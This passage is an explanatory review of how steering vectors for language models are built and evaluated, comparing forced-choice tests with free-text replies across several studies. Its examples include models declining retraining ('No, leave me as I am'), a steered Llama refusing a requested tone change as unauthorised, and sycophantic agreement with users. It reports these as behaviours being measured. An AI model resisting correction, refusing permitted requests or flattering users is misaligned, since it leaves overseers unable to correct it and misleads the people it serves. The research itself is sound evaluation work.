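Another objection is that a readout fitted to benchmark labels may detect whether an answer is right rather than whether the model takes it to be right. Jang and colleagues therefore fitted a second readout to the model's own yes/no verdicts. When the question was negated, the isolated version of this readout still predicted the ordinary verdict with a median AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.354 before isolation. On inputs where the ordinary and negated verdicts expressed opposite judgements, the isolated version's median AUROC was 0.953.

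This is good evidence that information about the model's ordinary verdict is still present after the instruction changes, but it doesn't show that the ordinary verdict is the model's real judgement and the negated one a mistake. The second readout is also more useful for moral dilemmas, which have no answer key.

AUROC is also unsuitable for testing some interventions because, like any comparison between answers, it would miss steering that made every answer seem more correct to the model. The experimenter could instead compare scores before and after steering, but adding a vector v to the hidden state adds w·v to the score even if nothing else in the model changes. Later layers can carry some of that addition forward. A higher score after steering is therefore weak evidence of a changed judgement unless the verdicts also change as each instruction requires.

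The results may not extend to larger models. The researchers repeated the main test on other models, up to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-32B. In that model, the readout fell to 0.42 under the negated question, while the isolated judgement came within 0.007 of a readout fitted to that question. But all the judgements had two possible outcomes, and the models answered with a single token or a short sentence. Nobody has yet shown that the same subspace separates judgement from expression in a model that reasons at length before answering.

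## Whether an effect on chosen options appears in free text

People who steer a language model usually want to change what it writes, but they often test a steering vector by checking which lettered option the model picks. The effects on chosen options and free text can differ. For example, a vector may make a model choose "Yes, I authorize this change" from a list but leave it just as resistant when a user proposes the change in conversation.

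### How a vector comes to carry a letter

Many of these tests use contrastive activation addition, a method from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). Earlier work had taken the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts. The newer method averages over hundreds of pairs, which makes the vector less noisy. Suppose the target behaviour is corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction or shutdown. The experimenter could proceed as follows:

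1. Write a question with two options, such as "May we retrain you? (A) Yes, go ahead. (B) No, leave me as I am."
2. Make two copies, and end one with "A", the letter of the corrigible option, and the other with "B".
3. Run the model on both copies and record the activations at the final letter.
4. Subtract the activations for "B" from those for "A".
5. Repeat this for every question and average the differences.

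The average is the steering vector, which the experimenter adds at every position after the prompt while the model answers new questions.

*AmbiSteer* (2026) tries pairs of this kind because the two texts differ only in the last letter. Two free replies would also differ in length, wording and topic, and the vector could pick up any of these. It is also unclear where to record the activations for a free reply. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) considers three options: just before the reply begins, at its last token, and averaged over the whole reply.

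The disadvantage of lettered pairs is that the vector can pick up the letter itself, as Gao and colleagues' vectors did. Let d be the part of the difference due to the behaviour and a the part due to reading "A" instead of "B". A pair contributes d + a if the target option is A, and d − a if it is B. If the target is A in a share q of the pairs, the vector is

d + (2q − 1)a

With q = 0.8, the vector contains 0.6a. If the experimenter assigns the letters at random in 400 pairs, the letter component is typically about 0.05a. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* averages each contrast over both orders, which on this account leaves no letter component. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* lists another remedy, removing the directions that directly raise the logits of the answer labels.

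### Steering that works backwards

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested the method on 40 datasets with Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. They assigned the letters to the options at random when building the vectors. They then measured the logit difference between the target option and the other one at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a line whose slope they call steerability.

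In every dataset, the slope varied widely between items and was negative for some, meaning that steering pushed those answers the wrong way. This happened for almost half the items in several datasets, which an average effect would not show.

Part of the variation came from the answer tokens. Steering moved the models towards the target answer more easily when it had a particular letter, and generally more easily when it was "Yes" than when it was "No". The favoured letter depended on the dataset: it was B in one about corrigibility and A in one about whether the model knows that it is a language model. Balanced training pairs didn't prevent this bias. Correcting for the unsteered model's letter preference wouldn't remove it either, because the bias affects how far steering shifts the answer from that initial preference.

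A bias toward one option letter can reverse the effect of steering on half the items. Suppose the slope is 1.2 when the target is A and −0.4 when it is B. The average slope of 0.4 suggests modest success, but steering has the opposite of the intended effect whenever the target is B. If the effects of letter and meaning add, the letter contributes 0.8 and the meaning only 0.4. Free text has no option letters, so only the effect of meaning could carry over. In Tan and colleagues' data, the answer tokens explained much of the variation in some datasets and little in others.

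They also added prompt instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The vectors often still worked, though less well on average, and they transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the instructions. This is a problem for anyone who wants to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) later confirmed the variation and partly explained it, using 36 datasets and Llama 2 7B. Steering was more reliable when the differences from individual training pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the vector clearly separated the two groups of training activations. An experimenter can check both before steering. For the same behaviour, vectors built from seven types of prompt pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, which suggests that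 part of each vector reflects the prompt rather than the behaviour.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, also found reversed effects on items where unsteered Llama already favoured the target answer. Steering towards that answer lowered its average probability on these items for all seven behaviours tested, by between 7 and 53 percentage points. Saturation could have prevented a rise, but it can't explain such large falls. The vectors still did well overall because they helped on the other items.

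### What Pres and colleagues asked of a test

All these results come from questions with two options. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) argues that a reliable test of steering should use open-ended prompts like those the model will receive in use, take account of the model's probabilities as well as its text, allow comparisons between behaviours, and compare the steered model with an unsteered baseline.

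To support the first requirement, they steered Llama 2 7B towards corrigibility and asked it to authorise a change to a more formal tone. When the prompt listed two options, the model chose to authorise the change. Without the options, it replied that it couldn't change its tone "without proper authorization". This is only one example, but it shows that the two formats can give opposite results with the same steering vector.

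In a second example, a model steered towards myopia, a preference for immediate rewards, was asked whether it wanted a new car now or a better one in a year. It wrote that it would prefer "the latter option" and wait, but "latter" and "immediate" had each had a 39% probability of being the next word. Another sample could have begun with the opposite preference, so someone who read a single reply without checking the probabilities would have missed the effect.

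Their own test is a forced-choice completion with whole replies as the continuations. GPT-4 wrote one reply that matched the behaviour and one that opposed it for each of 50 open questions, and Pres and colleagues measured how steering changed the log-likelihood of each. The table gives the average changes for the quarter of replies on which the unsteered model's preference for the behaviour was weakest. They rescaled the likelihoods, so the numbers are only useful for comparison:

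| Steering | Replies that match the target | Replies that oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| Towards truthfulness, by adjusting selected attention heads | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| Towards truthfulness, by subtracting a hallucination vector | +0.03 | −0.04 |
| Towards corrigibility | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Towards myopia | −0.02 | −0.05 |

In the last two rows, steering widens the gap between the replies by 0.03 in the intended direction but makes the target replies slightly less likely. Reporting only the gap would hide that decrease, just as a logit difference can hide a fall in the probability of both answers.

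This method keeps the precision of log-probabilities and needs no judge to read the replies. However, GPT-4 wrote the replies, so Llama might never write either one. Pres and colleagues list this as a limitation.

### The same vectors in both formats

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) provides a more systematic comparison, applying contrastive activation addition to seven behaviours in four instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On two-option questions, the method worked reliably on average. The average effect was 12.5 percentage points on the questions used to choose layers and strengths, and 12.4 points on a separate set. Vectors fitted to shuffled labels had almost no average effect.

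For the free-text test, Raj used the settings with the largest effect among those that appeared to cost at most 3 percentage points on any of three benchmarks. Each model answered 24 open prompts per behaviour with the vector subtracted, without steering and with the vector added. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the replies from 0 to 4 without knowing which model or condition produced them. The last two columns split the effect into the part that reverses with the vector's sign and the part that doesn't:

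| Behaviour | Subtracted | No steering | Added | Part that reverses | Part that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinion) | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 | 0.71 | −0.23 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 | 0.13 | −0.24 |
| Hallucination (inventing facts or accepting false premises) | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 | 0 | +0.22 |

The split is approximate because Raj chose the strength separately for each direction, but the three behaviours clearly differ. The sycophancy scores follow the steering in both directions. Refusal falls when Raj subtracts the vector, but it also falls slightly when Raj adds it. Saturation may be one reason it doesn't rise, since a reply that already refuses outright can't refuse more, but that wouldn't explain why it falls.

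The hallucination score rises by the same amount in both directions. This could happen if the vector disrupts the models generally, making them less accurate whichever way it points. The vector did better when Raj presented questions from TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions, with two options. Choices then moved in the intended direction in seven of eight combinations of model and direction. The vector worked on these new questions, so the change of format is probably a large part of why it failed in free text.

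Some steered replies also did not stop within the token limit. Raj reran every reply that reached the limit of 2,056 tokens with a limit of 4,096, but Llama 3.1 8B still failed to stop on 7 of 24 prompts when steered away from refusal and on 5 of 24 when steered towards hallucination. An A/B question can't show this, because the experimenter reads the answer from a single token. Raj excluded those 12 prompts from all three conditions, so the scores in the table cover only prompts where every reply ended.

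The check for side effects had a similar gap, because all three benchmarks used to limit the steering strength score fixed options. When the models wrote out solutions to school maths problems, their accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 percentage points. The test had only 64 problems, and the fall was statistically clear in 14 of 56 conditions, so the average is more informative than any single result.

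Raj didn't check the judge's scores against human ratings. But a faulty judge could produce these contrasts only if its errors differed across the three behaviours, which seems less likely than a real difference in how well the vectors transfer.

### Vectors built from text

Steering may still be able to control text despite poor transfer from letters to text. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered summaries of conversations, news and scientific papers in 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They built each vector from 100 pairs of texts that differed mainly in one property, with no answer letters.

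Steering shifted topic, sentiment and readability in the intended direction. In Llama 1B, the average sentiment of news summaries, on a scale from −1 to 1, went from −0.08 without steering to −0.55 at strength −2 and 0.79 at strength 2. Prompts that asked for a gloomier or more optimistic summary moved it only to −0.30 and 0.27. In the larger models, steering and prompting were about equally effective.

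Strong steering degraded the summaries in ways that a sentiment score doesn't measure. The models invented good or bad events to suit the requested tone, and at higher strengths they repeated words associated with the vector. Toxic summaries appeared only at high strengths, which Braun and colleagues attribute to safety training. These strengths were usually above 2, where the text was often little more than repeated insults. Larger models could be steered more strongly before their text deteriorated.

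Im and Li compared methods of building a vector in both formats, and their results agree better across formats than Raj's do. The mean difference beat three alternatives on all seven behaviours with lettered options. In free text, it came first on four behaviours and second on the other three. Im and Li built new vectors from full replies for the free-text test, so the agreement shows that a good method for one format is usually good for the other, but not that a vector fitted to letters will work in free text. *Where to Steer* (2026) reports the same kind of agreement for a method that chooses the layer separately for each input.

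In Im and Li's study, the size of the effect on chosen options did not match the size of the effect in free text. For refusal, the average probability of the target letter was 64 percentage points higher with the vector added than with it subtracted, the largest gap among the seven behaviours. In free text, the gap for refusal was only 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The behaviour with the smallest gap on options, a preference for one answer to a puzzle in decision theory, had the largest gap in free text, at 2.7 points. The vectors were also applied at different strengths in the two tests, so these figures don't isolate the effect of format, but they give no support for ranking behaviours by how much the vector changes the probability of the target letter.

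An effect found in one kind of free text may not hold in another. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), steering vectors for writing style worked in the setting used to build and tune them but had quite different effects on summaries and emails. For example, second-person narration transferred poorly, while a tweet-like style became stronger.

### A direct question as a check

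When steering fails to change an open response, a classification question can test whether the vector has any effect. Walsh and Barkett (2026) used one this way in *Representation Without Control*. They studied the realization effect, the finding that people take more risk after a loss that exists only on paper than after one they have settled, or realized.

They gave Gemma 3 4B descriptions of earlier gains and losses and asked it to write two numbers: a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk preference from 1 to 5. Their vector was the mean difference between settled and paper outcomes. It distinguished the two in the wager prompts, where the settled version scored higher along the vector in 80.6% of matched pairs.

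Steering along the direction hardly changed the wagers. The median change was zero at all five strengths, from −50 to 150. The average rose by 7 to 15 francs at every strength, including −50, so steering the opposite way did not reverse the effect. Only 473 to 483 of the 648 prompts at each strength gave a usable comparison, partly because the model often failed to return the requested numbers. A test with fixed options would have avoided that loss.

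Walsh and Barkett then asked the model to classify each scenario as REALIZED or PAPER, and compared the log-probabilities of the two labels. The last two columns follow from the others, because there were equal numbers of both kinds of scenario:

| Strength | Classified as REALIZED | Accuracy | Settled scenarios classified as REALIZED | Paper scenarios classified as REALIZED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
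| −100 | 12.0% | 51.2% | 13% | 11% |
| 0 | 14.0% | 52.0% | 16% | 12% |
| +100 | 19.8% | 51.5% | 21% | 18% |

The number of prompts classified as REALIZED moved in the expected direction, by about 38 at +100 and 13 at −100. It rose for both kinds of scenario. The model may have treated every outcome as more settled, or its threshold for the label REALIZED may have fallen.

A more basic problem with the check is that the model, before steering, labelled 86% of the scenarios PAPER and was barely more accurate than chance. Testing whether a vector affects a judgement requires a question that the unsteered model can answer. Walsh and Barkett also disclose that some prompts contained the classification instruction twice, and that they used a vector built from all the recorded pairs instead of the one from the wager test. They treat the result as diagnostic only and recommend repeating the check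 with both faults corrected.

The classification result is therefore too weak to show that the vector changed the model's view of the outcomes without changing its wagers. The vector may have had little effect on either. The evidence that it did not move the wagers is stronger, but comes from one model, steered at one layer and one token position.

### What each format costs

Like other short answers, chosen options take little compute to collect and are sensitive to small shifts. They also give every behaviour the same outcome measure, which makes it practical to compare many layers and strengths.

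Forced-choice questions can also be used to check results that depend on a language model as judge. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) relied mainly on judge-scored free text, then repeated the comparison with A/B questions from TruthfulQA, which required no judge. On these questions, its steering method came second on both models tested.

Free text is closer to how people use a model, and it exposes invented facts, repetition and replies that never end. But a judge has to score it. If the judge recognises 90% of sycophantic replies and wrongly flags 10% of the others, its errors shrink every difference in the rate of sycophancy by a fifth, so a true rise of 20 percentage points is measured as 16.

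That bias is predictable, but steering can cause a worse one by making replies harder to judge. Suppose steering leaves the share of sycophantic replies at 30%, and the judge catches 90% of them. If the share of non-sycophantic replies it wrongly flags rises from 10% to 20%, the measured rate of sycophancy rises from 34% to 41%. A human check of the judge should therefore include steered replies, especially awkward ones.

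### When options are enough

Forced-choice results are enough if the claim is only that a steering vector changes which answer the model favours when it can see the alternatives. The effect should still follow the meaning of the options when their letters are swapped, reverse when the vector's sign is reversed, and be larger than the effect of vectors fitted to shuffled labels. Forced-choice tests can also help narrow down which layers and strengths to test in free text, although a vector that fails on forced choices may still work in free text.

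If the claim is about what the model will write or how it will behave in use, the experimenter needs free text from the task the claim covers. A small test is enough to catch failures like those in Raj's study if it uses the same vector and strength, includes both signs and an unsteered baseline, and counts replies that never end.
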